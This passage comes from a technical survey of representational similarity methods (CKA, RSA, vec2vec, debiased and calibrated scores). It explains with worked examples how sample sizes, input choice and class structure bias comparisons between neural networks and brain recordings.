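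They then tested vec2vec on new texts, in batches of 8,192. When the two models had different base networks, the vector nearest to a translation belonged to the correct text 82 to 100 per cent of the time. Gromov–Wasserstein and related methods did little better than chance on these pairs, even though they received vectors for the same texts. Several other pairs shared the base network BERT, and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation.

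But vec2vec was unreliable and needed a lot of data. Only 3 of 15 training runs succeeded for one pair of models with different bases. When Jha and colleagues reduced one model's training set from a million texts to 50,000, accuracy for one pair fell from 92 to 81 per cent, and with 10,000 texts it fell to 1 per cent. Translators trained on the Wikipedia data also did much worse on medical records, with accuracy as low as 1 per cent for some pairs.

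Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, got similar or better accuracy with fewer than 60,000 texts and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. The method combines anchors with a search:

1. Group each model's vectors into 20 clusters.
2. Match the cluster centres by solving a quadratic assignment problem.
3. Use the matched centres as anchors to find approximate matches for individual texts.
4. Fit a rotation to those matches, then repeatedly update the matches and the rotation.

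Repeating the first two steps 30 times and combining the results reduces the effect of bad matches. Across 20 translations between five models, accuracy was 96 to 100 per cent. Matching a few clusters avoids searching the enormous number of possible pairings between individual texts.

The same approach works less well between images and text. In 2026, Schnaus and colleagues introduced GeoWarP, which matches 30 image clusters with 30 text clusters by maximising CKA, then refines a rotation on individual inputs. On COCO, with no image's own caption in the training set, an average of 15.4 per cent of captions ranked ahead of the correct one across 21 pairs of models, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 0.06 per cent for CLIP. GeoWarP can usually find captions about similar things, but not the exact caption.

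The average also hides many failures. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran the GeoWarP procedure five times on each of 21 model pairs and counted an error above 0.05 as a failure. Of the 105 runs, 68 failed. They then combined seven image models' activations into one representation and three text models' activations into another, and matched the two combined representations instead. There were no failures, and the average error fell from 0.146 to 0.010. The combined representations had a CKA of 0.73 on matched pairs, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for the individual models. The improvement still depended on some matched inputs, because all the image models had to see the same images and all the text models the same texts.

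An average error of 0.01 would still put about 400 of 40,000 captions ahead of the right one. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) had objected that blind matching worked only in restricted settings and did not scale to real-world data. Yin and colleagues' result, with about 41,000 images and as many captions, weakens that objection for broad similarities in content, but it doesn't show that exact matching works at this scale.

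### The two sets must cover similar content

All of these methods assume that the two sets of inputs have similar content. In mini-vec2vec, for example, the texts are different but come from the same dataset, so both models are likely to produce clusters for the same topics. GeoWarP also found broad matches when the images and captions came from different datasets, so the sources need not be identical. But if network A's inputs are all animals and network B's are all vehicles, no correct pairing exists. A search would still return a pairing, and it could score highly if the two sets happened to have similar shapes. Spectra have the same limitation, because changing the inputs can change a network's spectrum even when the network stays the same.

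The assumption can also fail for individual concepts. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers give the example of "freedom of speech", which a language model can represent but which has no obvious counterpart in photographs.

The networks must also arrange that content in similar ways, which is often what a researcher wants to test. Recovering most of a set of hidden true pairs through a blind search is strong evidence of similar arrangements, because random pairing would recover very few. A failed search is much weaker evidence of a difference, because the inputs may cover different topics or the algorithm may have missed the best pairing.

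## How many inputs and neurons a reliable score needs

A CKA score can be badly wrong even when every row is correctly matched. Two unrelated networks can score close to 1 if there are too few inputs, and two samples from the same brain region can score far below 1 if too few neurons are recorded.

### Why unrelated networks score above zero

Shuffling the rows of Y removes any relationship between the inputs in the two networks, so the average score over all shuffles is the score to expect by chance. The four pictures have 24 possible orders, which give six different scores, each from four orders. The scores depend on where B's strong pattern (eigenvalue 36) and weak pattern (eigenvalue 4) land relative to A's:

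| B's pattern on A's animal–vehicle pattern | B's pattern on A's size pattern | CKA | Debiased CKA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| strong | weak | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| strong | none | 0.964 | 0.941 |
| weak | strong | 0.348 | −0.179 |
| none | strong | 0.241 | −0.373 |
| weak | none | 0.107 | −0.617 |
| none | weak | 0.027 | −0.763 |

The first row is the correct matching, and the third includes the swap of dog and car. The six CKA scores average 0.446. (The last column uses a correction explained below, and averages 0.)

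There is a formula for this average. Suppose that K and L are already centred. Averaging L over all shuffles gives a table whose diagonal entries are all equal and whose other entries are all equal. The diagonal still adds up to tr(L) and every row still sums to zero, so the table must be H multiplied by tr(L)/(n − 1). The numerator of CKA therefore averages tr(K)tr(L)/(n − 1), while the denominator stays the same:

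$$\text{average CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K)\,\mathrm{tr}(L)}{(n-1)\,\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F}.$$

For the four pictures, this is 20 × 40 / (3 × 597.4) = 0.446.

H is also, up to scale, the centred kernel matrix of n inputs that are all equally far apart. The average is the product of the two networks' CKAs with that arrangement, which are 0.70 for A and 0.64 for B. The CKA expected by chance is therefore higher when each network spaces its inputs more evenly.

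The ratio tr(K)/‖K‖ is the square root of the effective dimension, which is 1.47 for A and 1.22 for B. So the chance score is the geometric mean of the two effective dimensions, divided by n − 1. A layer's effective dimension can't exceed its number of neurons, but it is often much smaller. If two layers of 4,096 neurons each have an effective dimension of 50 on 1,000 inputs, their chance score is about 0.05.

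The chance score is much higher when the neurons are independent. For two layers of d independent Gaussian neurons with equal variance, the effective dimension is about nd/(n + d), so the chance score is about d/(n + d). It is 0.5 when there are as many neurons as inputs. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, quote a more general version from earlier work, for layers of different widths:

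$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+n/d_A)(1+n/d_B)}}.$$

Networks that really are similar also get inflated scores. Gröger and colleagues analyse two layers of Gaussian neurons in which each neuron has a partner in the other layer. If partners have a correlation of 0.5, the true CKA is 0.25, meaning the score with unlimited inputs. With n inputs, the expected score is roughly (0.25n + d)/(n + d). For 1,000 inputs:

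| Neurons per layer | Chance score | Score when the true CKA is 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 8,000 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

As the two layers get wider, the inputs become almost equally far apart in both, and the score approaches 1 regardless of how similar the layers really are.

Gröger and colleagues found the same dependence on width in trained networks. They compared image models from the same family, with similar training but different widths, on the same 1,024 images. The 95th percentile of the shuffled scores rose with the combined width of the two models, with a correlation of 0.88.

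Other scores have different chance levels. For RSA with Spearman correlation, the chance level stays near zero at any width, because the score leaves out the diagonal and ignores the average distance. The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two networks have in common. Its chance level for n inputs is k/(n − 1), since each neighbour in one network has that probability of being a neighbour in the other. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.01. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, the average CCA correlation between unrelated layers was highest when the number of neurons was close to the number of inputs.

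### Debiased CKA

Most of the chance score comes from comparing each input with itself. An input is always very similar to itself in both networks, so the diagonals of K and L agree even when nothing else does. Le Song and colleagues derived an estimate of HSIC in 2012 that removes this effect. For centred K and L, it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(KL)-\frac{n}{n-2}\sum_i K_{ii}L_{ii}+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K)\,\mathrm{tr}(L)}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right].$$

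The second term removes the self-comparisons, including their effect on the rest of the table through centring. The third term adds back the part that the second removes twice. Debiased CKA replaces each of the three HSIC values in the CKA formula with this estimate.

For the correctly matched pictures, the bracket is 592 − 2 × 200 + 800/6 = 325.3. It is 138.7 for A with itself and 778.7 for B with itself, which gives a debiased CKA of 0.990. If the dog and car are swapped in B, the first term falls to 208 and the score becomes −0.179. Unlike ordinary CKA, debiased CKA can be negative. A negative score means that the networks' representations are less similar than they would be on average by chance.

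The correction barely changes the matched score, and 0.990 is still very weak evidence that A and B are similar. Four pictures can form only a few distinct arrangements, so one in six shuffles gives exactly the same score. Debiasing corrects the average chance score but doesn't remove the variation around it.

That variation depends only on the number of inputs. Over all possible shuffles, debiased CKA has a mean of exactly 0 and a standard deviation of

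$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n(n-3)}},$$

whatever the width or kernel. This is because debiasing turns each network's table into one with a zero diagonal and rows that sum to zero. Such tables form a space of n(n − 3)/2 dimensions, and shuffling doesn't favour any direction in it. For four pictures, the standard deviation is 0.71. It shrinks quickly with more inputs:

| Inputs | Chance score of ordinary CKA, 1,000 independent neurons per layer | Standard deviation of debiased CKA under shuffling |
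| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.0014 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.00014 |

A hundred inputs are therefore often enough to detect some similarity between two networks, but measuring how similar they are takes more. If each network has one neuron and the two neurons have a true correlation of 0.5, the true CKA is 0.25. For Gaussian activations, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.075 with 100 inputs and 0.024 with 1,000, much larger than the variation under shuffling.

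### Recording only some of the neurons

Debiased CKA has a different problem when the recorded neurons are a sample from a larger population, as in almost all brain recordings. Chun and colleagues show that it then underestimates the similarity of the full populations. If every neuron has the same variance, the expected score is about

$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\dfrac{\gamma_A-1}{d_A}\right)\left(1+\dfrac{\gamma_B-1}{d_B}\right)}},$$

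where γ is the effective dimension of a full population and d is the number of neurons recorded from it. Suppose that two populations are identical and have an effective dimension of 101. Recording 100 different neurons from each gives a score of about 0.5 instead of 1. Recording 1,000 from each gives about 0.91. Showing the animals more pictures doesn't help.

The cause is again self-comparison, this time between neurons. A network's HSIC with itself is an average over all pairs of its neurons, and it includes each neuron paired with itself. These pairs have large values, so they inflate the denominator of CKA. The numerator pairs A's neurons with B's, so it has no such terms. Chun and colleagues leave out the self-pairs. If $x_j$ is column j of X, the corrected value for network A is

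$$\frac{1}{d(d-1)}\sum_{j\neq k}\mathrm{HSIC}_u\big(x_jx_j^\top,\;x_kx_k^\top\big).$$

Dividing K and L by the number of neurons in their respective networks makes the numerator an average over pairs of neurons too. Xiong and colleagues give a faster way to compute the sum, in which the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of neurons rather than its square. The correction still needs a reasonable number of neurons. In the four-picture example, network A has only two neurons, which are uncorrelated, and its corrected HSIC with itself is negative.

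Chun and colleagues tested the correction on recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys that saw thousands of photographs. They compared separate groups of electrodes in the same region of one monkey, where the true score should be 1 on average. Ordinary and debiased CKA both gave scores that were much too low and changed with the number of electrodes, while the corrected score was close to 1 even with few electrodes.

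They then compared the same region across the two monkeys. The corrected score was about 0.6 for V1 (the first cortical stage of visual processing), 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT (a later region that responds to objects). Two convolutional networks matched IT less well than V1, but the monkeys' agreement with each other fell by a similar factor. Relative to that agreement, the networks were about equally close to all three regions, so their lower score for IT doesn't by itself show that they are poor models of it. For V4 and IT, the uncorrected scores between the networks and the brain were still changing when the researchers used every available electrode.

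Earlier work recommended debiased CKA for recordings with few neurons because it gives zero for unrelated random matrices of any width. Chun and colleagues point out that it is correct there only because the true score is zero. The bias multiplies the true score, so it lowers scores above zero but leaves a score of zero unchanged.

Whether an artificial network needs the neuron correction depends on whether the researcher wants to compare the particular neurons in each network or the populations they come from. Chun and colleagues compare populations. In their synthetic test, random linear neurons all receive the same Gaussian inputs, and two groups of these neurons count as perfectly similar because infinitely many of them would preserve the arrangement of the inputs exactly. Gröger and colleagues compare the particular neurons, and they use a very similar set-up, with two random linear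 networks, as an example of networks that share no systematic structure. For a trained layer, the particular neurons usually seem like the right target, and a researcher can record all of them, which makes the correction unnecessary. It becomes relevant again if the researcher keeps a random 1,000 of a layer's 16,384 activations to save memory.

### Calibrating a score with shuffled rows

Debiased HSIC works only for scores built from HSIC. Gröger and colleagues propose a calibration that works for any similarity score with a known maximum:

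1. Compute the score s with the rows matched.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y at random and recompute the score, at least 200 times.
3. Put all the scores in order, including s, and find the threshold τ that about 5 per cent of them exceed. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st smallest of 201 scores.
4. Report 0 if s is no higher than τ. Otherwise, report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), for a score whose maximum is 1.

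A raw score of 0.6 becomes a calibrated score of 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, and 0.5 if the threshold is 0.2. A perfect score stays at 1. For the four pictures, so many shuffles reach the raw score of 0.991 that the threshold is normally 0.991 too, which makes the calibrated score 0.

Besides keeping the maximum at 1, the rescaling can also bring the score close to the true CKA. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 neurons per layer and a true CKA of 0.25, the raw score was about 0.625 and the average chance score was 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 0.5 gives 0.25, the true value. Gröger and colleagues use a threshold slightly above the average chance score, so their method would give a slightly lower result. In their simulations, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA.

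Their calibration also gives a p-value, the share of the 201 scores at least as high as s. The p-value is worth reporting with the calibrated score, because a calibrated score of 0 can mean either that the networks are unrelated or that there are too few inputs to tell.

Shuffling takes little compute for CKA and RSA because it only reorders a table the researcher has already computed. On a 2017 graphics card, 200 shuffles of linear CKA took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers.

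The guarantee that unrelated networks get a positive score at most 5 per cent of the time assumes exchangeability, which means that if the networks are unrelated, every pairing of their rows is equally likely. This assumption fails when the rows come in groups, such as tokens from the same sentence or frames from the same video.

If a layer's activations were the same for every token in a sentence, 100 sentences of 20 tokens each would give 2,000 rows but only 100 distinct inputs. For two unrelated layers of 100 independent neurons, the score expected by chance would be 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5. Shuffling individual tokens breaks up the sentences and gives an average of only 0.025, so the unrelated layers would seem much more similar than chance. Debiased CKA would also overstate their similarity, because it removes each token's comparison with itself but not with its 19 copies. Shuffling whole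 sentences keeps each sentence's tokens together and gives the right baseline. In real data, activations differ between tokens in a sentence, so the error would usually be smaller.

### Reporting the best pair of layers

Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs of layers. Even if the networks were unrelated, about 38 of those pairs would exceed their own 5 per cent thresholds on average. Deeper networks have more pairs, so they can seem more similar just because there are more chances of a high score. They also tend to be wider, which raises the score each pair would get by chance.

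To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues include the search over layer pairs in the calibration. They shuffle the inputs once, apply that order to every layer of network B, recompute the scores for all the pairs and record the maximum. They repeat this to get a distribution of chance maxima, which they use to set the threshold. Every layer of B needs the same shuffle because neighbouring layers usually have similar activations, and shuffling each layer separately would break that relationship and give the wrong distribution.

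They tested this on artificial networks whose layers contained independent random numbers. The highest raw CKA rose as the number of layers grew from 2 to 128. Calibrating each pair's score before taking the maximum left some inflation, but calibrating the maximum itself removed it. Gröger and colleagues later used this method to reanalyse the evidence that vision and language models converge.

### Centred kernel distance

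Even with every self-comparison removed, a CKA estimate is still slightly biased. It divides one estimate by the square root of the product of two others, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Xiong and colleagues prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator, so "debiased" CKA only reduces the bias. They also show that the limit of ordinary CKA can depend on whether the number of inputs or the number of neurons grows first. For example, the chance score d/(n + d) approaches 0 if n grows with d fixed, and 1 if d grows with n fixed.

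They therefore study a related measure that avoids the division, the centred kernel distance (CKD). Its square is

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)+\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)-2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L),$$

after dividing each kernel matrix by its number of neurons. Adding and subtracting unbiased estimates gives an unbiased estimate, so the corrections described above are enough. The numerator's correction for inputs goes into the last term, and the correction for both inputs and neurons goes into the first two.

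Xiong and colleagues prove a bound on how much this estimate varies from sample to sample. For n inputs and $d_A$ and $d_B$ neurons, let

$$\varepsilon=\frac1n+\frac1{d_A}+\frac1{d_B}.$$

The variance is then at most a constant times $\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2$. The estimate is therefore more precise when the two networks are more similar.

The rate of improvement doesn't depend on how many dimensions the inputs have. Estimating CKD requires only averages over pairs of inputs and neurons, whereas learning how a single neuron responds to every possible photograph could require a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

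The bound also suggests how to divide effort between inputs and neurons. With 100 of each, ε is 0.03. Showing 10,000 images instead of 100 lowers it only to about 0.02, because the neuron terms don't change. Doubling both to 200 lowers it to 0.015. If images and neurons take about as much effort to add, it is therefore more efficient to use similar numbers of each. Xiong and colleagues tested this on ten systems (four trained networks and three brain regions in each of two monkeys). Using similar numbers of images and neurons ranked the similarities between systems about as well as, or better than, using ten times as many of only one.

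But the bound doesn't show how many inputs are enough for a given precision. Even for activations scaled to between 0 and 1, the proof guarantees only that the constant is at most 65,536, and Xiong and colleagues did not try to lower it. They recommend estimating the error by resampling both inputs and neurons. Resampling is unreliable when CKD is close to zero, and a permutation test is one alternative. The advice to balance inputs and neurons applies only when the neurons are a sample. If a researcher records a whole layer and cares only about that layer, the neuron terms don't matter, and adding inputs keeps reducing the error.

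The main disadvantage of CKD is that it depends on scale. In the four-picture example, the squared distance between A and B is 6.25 before any corrections. If we double all of A's activations, the squared distance between A and its doubled copy is 38.25, although their CKA is 1. By this measure, A is closer to B than to its doubled copy. This scale dependence seems like a good reason to prefer CKA for networks whose activations have arbitrary scales. Xiong and colleagues don't argue that CKD is better in general.

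Brain recordings also contain noise that changes each time the animal sees a picture. If the noise is independent across neurons, the CKA estimate stays unbiased with one presentation per picture. If the noise is correlated across neurons, as it often is in the brain, removing the bias requires two presentations and a version of the estimator that skips products of responses from the same trial. More presentations would make each response less noisy but aren't needed to remove the bias, so the time may be better used to show new pictures.

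### Estimating CKA in batches

For 50,000 inputs, each kernel matrix has 2.5 billion entries. A researcher can save memory by splitting the inputs into random batches, computing HSIC in each and combining the results:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{batch}}=\frac{\sum_b \mathrm{HSIC}_u(K_b,L_b)}{\sqrt{\sum_b \mathrm{HSIC}_u(K_b,K_b)}\;\sqrt{\sum_b \mathrm{HSIC}_u(L_b,L_b)}}.$$

Here $K_b$ and $L_b$ are the kernel matrices for batch b. With 100 batches of 500 inputs, each matrix has only 250,000 entries.

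The estimate has to use debiased HSIC, because with ordinary HSIC the chance score depends on batch size, not the total number of inputs. For layers of 1,000 independent neurons and batches of 100, the chance score would be about 0.91 however many batches there were.

Adding up the HSIC values across batches before dividing is also better than averaging the batches' CKA scores. Chun and colleagues analyse this for independent experiments, such as several laboratories that each use their own animals and images. If the HSIC estimates are unbiased, the remaining bias from the division is inversely proportional to the number of experiments, whereas averaging CKA scores would keep each experiment's bias.

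Batching loses some information because it includes only pairs of inputs from the same batch, about 1 per cent of all pairs in the example with 50,000 inputs. The batches must also be random. If the files are sorted by class and each batch contains a single class, cats are never compared with trucks, and the score measures only how the networks arrange inputs within classes.

Linear CKA often doesn't need this approximation. The matrix $Y^\top X$ is a sum over inputs, so a program can add up each batch's contribution and subtract the effect of the neuron means at the end, which gives the exact score for the full set. The debiased version also needs the squared length of each input's centred activations, which requires a second pass through the data. The exact calculation works well for layers with a few thousand neurons, but the approximation is still useful for very wide layers and for other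 kernels.

### Choosing the number of inputs

A researcher can calculate the chance score before deciding how many inputs to use, since the formula uses only the trace and norm of each network's kernel matrix. To keep the chance score of ordinary CKA below 0.05, the number of inputs must be about 20 times the geometric mean of the effective dimensions. The effective dimension can rise with more inputs, so the researcher should recalculate it on the larger set. For two layers of 1,000 independent neurons, staying below 0.05 would take about 19,000 inputs. Debiased CKA removes the bias without such a large set, although more inputs still give a more precise score.

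For a whole layer of an artificial network, 1,000 independent inputs are a reasonable starting point for debiased CKA. In the one-neuron example, 1,000 inputs gave a standard error of 0.024, so a difference of 0.02 between two models could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error would be about 0.0075. These figures are only a rough guide because the error also depends on the networks. Computing the score on random subsets of increasing size shows whether it levels off as inputs are added.

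A researcher can estimate the error by bootstrapping the inputs and leaving out comparisons between copies of the same input, as in RSA. When comparing two models with a third, it is best to compute both scores on the same resampled inputs and look at the difference, because much of the error may be common to both.

More inputs reduce only the error from random sampling. If the probe set contains only photographs of dogs, adding more of them makes the score more precise only for dogs.

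## How the choice of inputs changes the result

A CKA or RSA score measures how similar two networks are on one distribution of inputs. A large but biased sample therefore gives a precise estimate of their similarity on a distribution other than the intended one.

Suppose we have an unlimited collection of photographs of animals and vehicles. In each class, half the photographs show large things and half show dark things, and size and colour are unrelated. Network A is the same as before: one neuron is at 2 for animals and −2 for vehicles, and the other is at 1 for small things and −1 for large ones. Network C has a neuron at 3 for animals and −3 for vehicles, and another at 1 for light things and −1 for dark ones. Their CKA depends on the share of animals in the probe set:

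| Share of animals | Linear CKA |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.964 |
| 90% | 0.785 |
| 99% | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0 |

The networks are the same in every row. If p is the share of animals, the variance of A's animal–vehicle neuron is 16p(1 − p), which is 4 for a balanced set, 1.44 at 90 per cent animals and 0 when there are no vehicles. The variance of its size neuron is always 1. As vehicles become rarer, the score depends less on the animal–vehicle distinction, which the networks share, and more on size and colour, which they do not.

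### How well similarities carry over between datasets

Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured how much the choice of inputs matters for real models. They computed linear CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets, which gave 2,016 scores per dataset. They then correlated the scores for each pair of datasets. A high correlation means that the model pairs most similar on one dataset are also the most similar on the other.

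The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The order of the pairs is fairly stable, but one dataset's scores still leave over 40 per cent of the variation in another's unexplained. The correlation also ignores any change in the overall level of the scores, so a pair with a CKA of 0.6 on one dataset could have a different CKA on another. Pairs of models with middling average scores varied more between datasets than pairs with very high or very low averages.

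Sampling noise is unlikely to explain why the result changes with the inputs. The linear CKA between six representative models stayed stable when Ciernik and colleagues measured it on 500 random subsets of 10,000 images from ImageNet.

The models' training objective had the most effect on how well their similarities carried over between datasets. Of the 64 models, 30 learned to predict labels, 14 learned to match images with text, and 20 were self-supervised, meaning they learned from images alone. Similarities involving self-supervised models carried over best, while those between label-trained and image–text models carried over worst. The image–text models were the most similar to one another, but their relative similarities were less consistent across datasets than those of the self-supervised models. Architecture and model size mattered less.

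Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions push a model towards particular categories, so its representations generalise less well to images outside them. But the models' training objectives varied along with their training data. For example, all the models trained on the 21,000-category version of ImageNet learned from labels, and only image–text models had trained on the largest datasets. Training data did matter in a smaller test of four convolutional architectures, where similarities were more consistent between networks trained on photographs of scenes than between the same architectures trained on ImageNet.

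Correlations were also higher between datasets of the same type, such as two collections of varied everyday photographs. A dataset of aircraft and two medical datasets (retinal photographs and tissue scans) correlated weakly with almost all the others. A study that compares models only on ImageNet therefore gives little reason to expect the same similarities on tissue scans.

Ciernik and colleagues also tested whether models that perform similarly have similar representations. For each dataset, they trained a simple classifier on every model's activations and compared each pair's difference in accuracy with its CKA. On datasets limited to one kind of thing, such as flowers or pets, models with similar accuracy usually had similar representations, though a dataset of house numbers was an exception. The relationship was also strong on three datasets of textures, facial expressions and simulated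 scenes, but consistently weak on medical and satellite images. It was weakest on ImageNet, where many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations.

One possible reason is that ImageNet photographs offer many clues to the right label, including the background, so models can succeed in different ways. There are fewer ways to tell one flower from another.

### When categories dominate

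In the balanced collection of animals and vehicles, networks A and C had a CKA score of 0.964 even though their representations shared only the distinction between animals and vehicles. Real probe sets often contain hundreds of categories, and any two competent classifiers will separate most of them. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) argues that on such sets CKA mainly measures how well both networks do the task and is a poor measure of whether they represent individual images similarly.

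To see why, split the activation matrix into X = M + W. Row i of M is the average activation of input i's class, and row i of W is how far input i deviates from that average. The centred kernel matrix becomes

$$HKH=H\big(MM^\top+MW^\top+WM^\top+WW^\top\big)H.$$

When the classes are far apart, the first term is much larger than the others. Differences between classes account for 80 per cent of the variance in network A and 90 per cent in network C, and CKA amplifies their effect because it weights each pattern by the product of the two networks' eigenvalues. If all the inputs belong to one class, every row of M is the same, so centring gives HM = 0 and leaves only $HWW^\top H$, the variation within the class.

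In a 2026 competition, Re-Align, a workshop on comparing representations, asked entrants to pick 1,000 images on which vision models' representations differed as much as possible. The score was 1 minus the average CKA over all pairs of about 141 models. The winning entry, *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, used only photographs of dogs and their wild relatives. It started with 6,250 images from 125 ImageNet categories and searched for the 1,000 that gave the lowest average CKA among 25 of the models. On the full set of models, its images gave an average CKA of 0.446, compared with 0.607 for an entry near the bottom of the leaderboard.

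The result doesn't show how much of the reduction came from using only dogs, because the search also favoured images that lowered the score. A random sample of dog photographs would separate the two effects. Using only dogs also doesn't remove categories altogether, as *Dogs aren't Cars* suggests. ImageNet classifiers learn to distinguish breeds, so similarities in how they represent breeds can still raise the score.

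The competition's other track asked for the 20 models with the highest average CKA. In the winning entry, *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, the best set consisted mostly of small convolutional networks and averaged 0.7587, contrary to the initial expectation that vision transformers would be the most alike. On a stand-in set of images, these networks averaged 0.675 and a set of only transformers averaged 0.493.

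*Dogs aren’t Cars* attributes this to capacity, arguing that small networks all end up alike because they have little room for anything beyond the categories the task requires. This is plausible, but larger convolutional networks from the ResNet family scored almost as high, at 0.7363, so convolution itself may explain much of the similarity. Comparing the small networks on dogs alone would be a more direct test. If they agree mainly about broad categories, their score should fall sharply.

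Networks can be scored within classes by using inputs from a single class, as the dog entry did, or by keeping a mixed probe set and subtracting each class's average activation before computing the score. Subtraction removes M and leaves W. For networks A and C, either method lowers CKA from 0.964 to 0. Subtraction uses all the data, but it requires class labels, and its result depends on how finely the labels divide the inputs. For example, subtracting a single average for "animal" keeps the difference between cats and dogs, which subtracting separate averages would remove.

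Debiased CKA is especially useful for within-class comparisons. These comparisons remove the largest patterns in the representations, and the remaining variance is usually spread over more dimensions, which raises the score that ordinary CKA gives by chance.

Agreement on categories is still a real similarity between networks. If a researcher wants to know whether two models separate animals from vehicles, removing the class averages would discard the information they need. The within-class score matters when the claim is that two networks represent individual images in the same way, and it is often much lower. Mehrer and colleagues found the same gap when they compared class averages with individual images.

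### Similarity that is already in the pixels

Even untrained networks can score highly, because images that are similar pixel by pixel tend to produce similar activations in the first few layers of almost any network. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed this with ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier. They made two random networks by adding large random numbers to every weight of a trained one. On 20 images, the first layers of the random networks had a CKA of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the trained network and a copy fine-tuned on similar images.

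With so few images, chance agreement may account for part of both scores. But both random layers roughly preserved the distances between the original images, so the 0.99 correctly reflects a similar arrangement of the inputs, though it doesn't show that the networks had learned the same thing.

Cui and colleagues propose removing the part of each network's kernel matrix that the inputs' own similarities can predict:

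1. Compute a kernel matrix $K^0$ directly from the inputs, for example from the pixel values.
2. Find the multiple of $K^0$ that best fits K by least squares. The coefficient is $\hat\alpha=\sum_{ij}K^0_{ij}K_{ij}\,/\sum_{ij}(K^0_{ij})^2$.
3. Subtract it to get $K-\hat\alpha K^0$, and do the same for L with its own coefficient.
4. The result may have negative eigenvalues, which a valid kernel matrix can't have. Set these to zero.
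5. Compute CKA from the two corrected matrices.

For RSA, the same regression uses squared distances. Step 4 is unnecessary because RSA ends with a Spearman correlation, which doesn't require valid kernels.

After the correction, the trained pair scored higher than the random networks (0.72 versus 0.43), as expected. Rotating or uniformly rescaling a network's activations still doesn't change the corrected scores.

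A larger test compared a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with 50 trained on CIFAR-10. Cui and colleagues expected the early layers to learn similar features, so these pairs should score higher than pairs of random networks. They made random networks in two ways, by adding noise to the trained weights or by shuffling them. The table shows the share of trained pairs that scored significantly above the random ones in the first five of the network's eight blocks of layers:

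| Block | CKA, noise | CKA, shuffled | Corrected CKA, noise | Corrected CKA, shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The correction helped most in blocks 3 and 4. In block 6, the corrected version identified 2 per cent of the trained pairs when compared with shuffled networks and none when compared with noisy ones. In the last two blocks, neither version identified any, perhaps because the networks had learned different classes.

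The benefit of the correction varied in other tests. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian text, and expected it to change more for languages that differed more from English. The correlation between the similarity of the languages and the similarity of the models rose from −0.36 with ordinary CKA to 0.92 with the correction. But when they used the scores to predict which image classifiers would have similar accuracy on distorted images, the average correlation rose only from 0.139 to 0.145.

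A serious objection is that the regression does not distinguish between a pattern a network copied from the pixels and a learned pattern that happens to coincide with it. Suppose that in the four-picture example the animals have green backgrounds and the vehicles grey ones, and that this is the only pattern in the pixels. $K^0$ then contains only the animal–vehicle pattern, and subtracting it removes that pattern from both networks, even if they recognise animals by their shape and ignore the background. For the version of B that shares only the animal–vehicle pattern with A, the score falls from 0.964 to 0.

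The correction can also remove too little. It assumes that the inputs' similarities add linearly to a network's own, which Cui and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong in deeper layers. When they subtracted the previous layer's kernel matrix instead of the pixels', they identified more of the trained pairs in deep blocks, but they also discarded what the networks had computed in all the earlier layers. Two images can also share a texture or an outline while having quite different pixels, and regressing on $K^0$ would leave that similarity in place.

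It seems best to report both the ordinary and corrected scores, with the score of randomly initialised networks as a baseline. A large gap between the ordinary and corrected scores means that the pixels could account for much of the agreement, but it doesn't show that they do.

### Mimic and modulation effects

The choice of inputs can also make networks that respond to different features look alike. Suppose that in a set of animal photographs, all the small animals are light and all the large ones are dark. Network A responds to size and network C to colour, but they arrange these photographs identically, so their CKA is 1. In a set where size and colour are unrelated, their CKA is 0.

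In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2023), Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues call a misleadingly high score a mimic effect and a change in score between sets of inputs a modulation effect. They demonstrated both in four studies.

The first example used two clusters of 50 points in a plane. One system measured similarity by the distance between points, and the other by the angle between them from the origin. When the clusters were centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1), they were far apart in both distance and angle, so the two systems' similarity tables were highly correlated. When the clusters were centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8), they were far apart but lay in the same direction from the origin, and the correlation was low.

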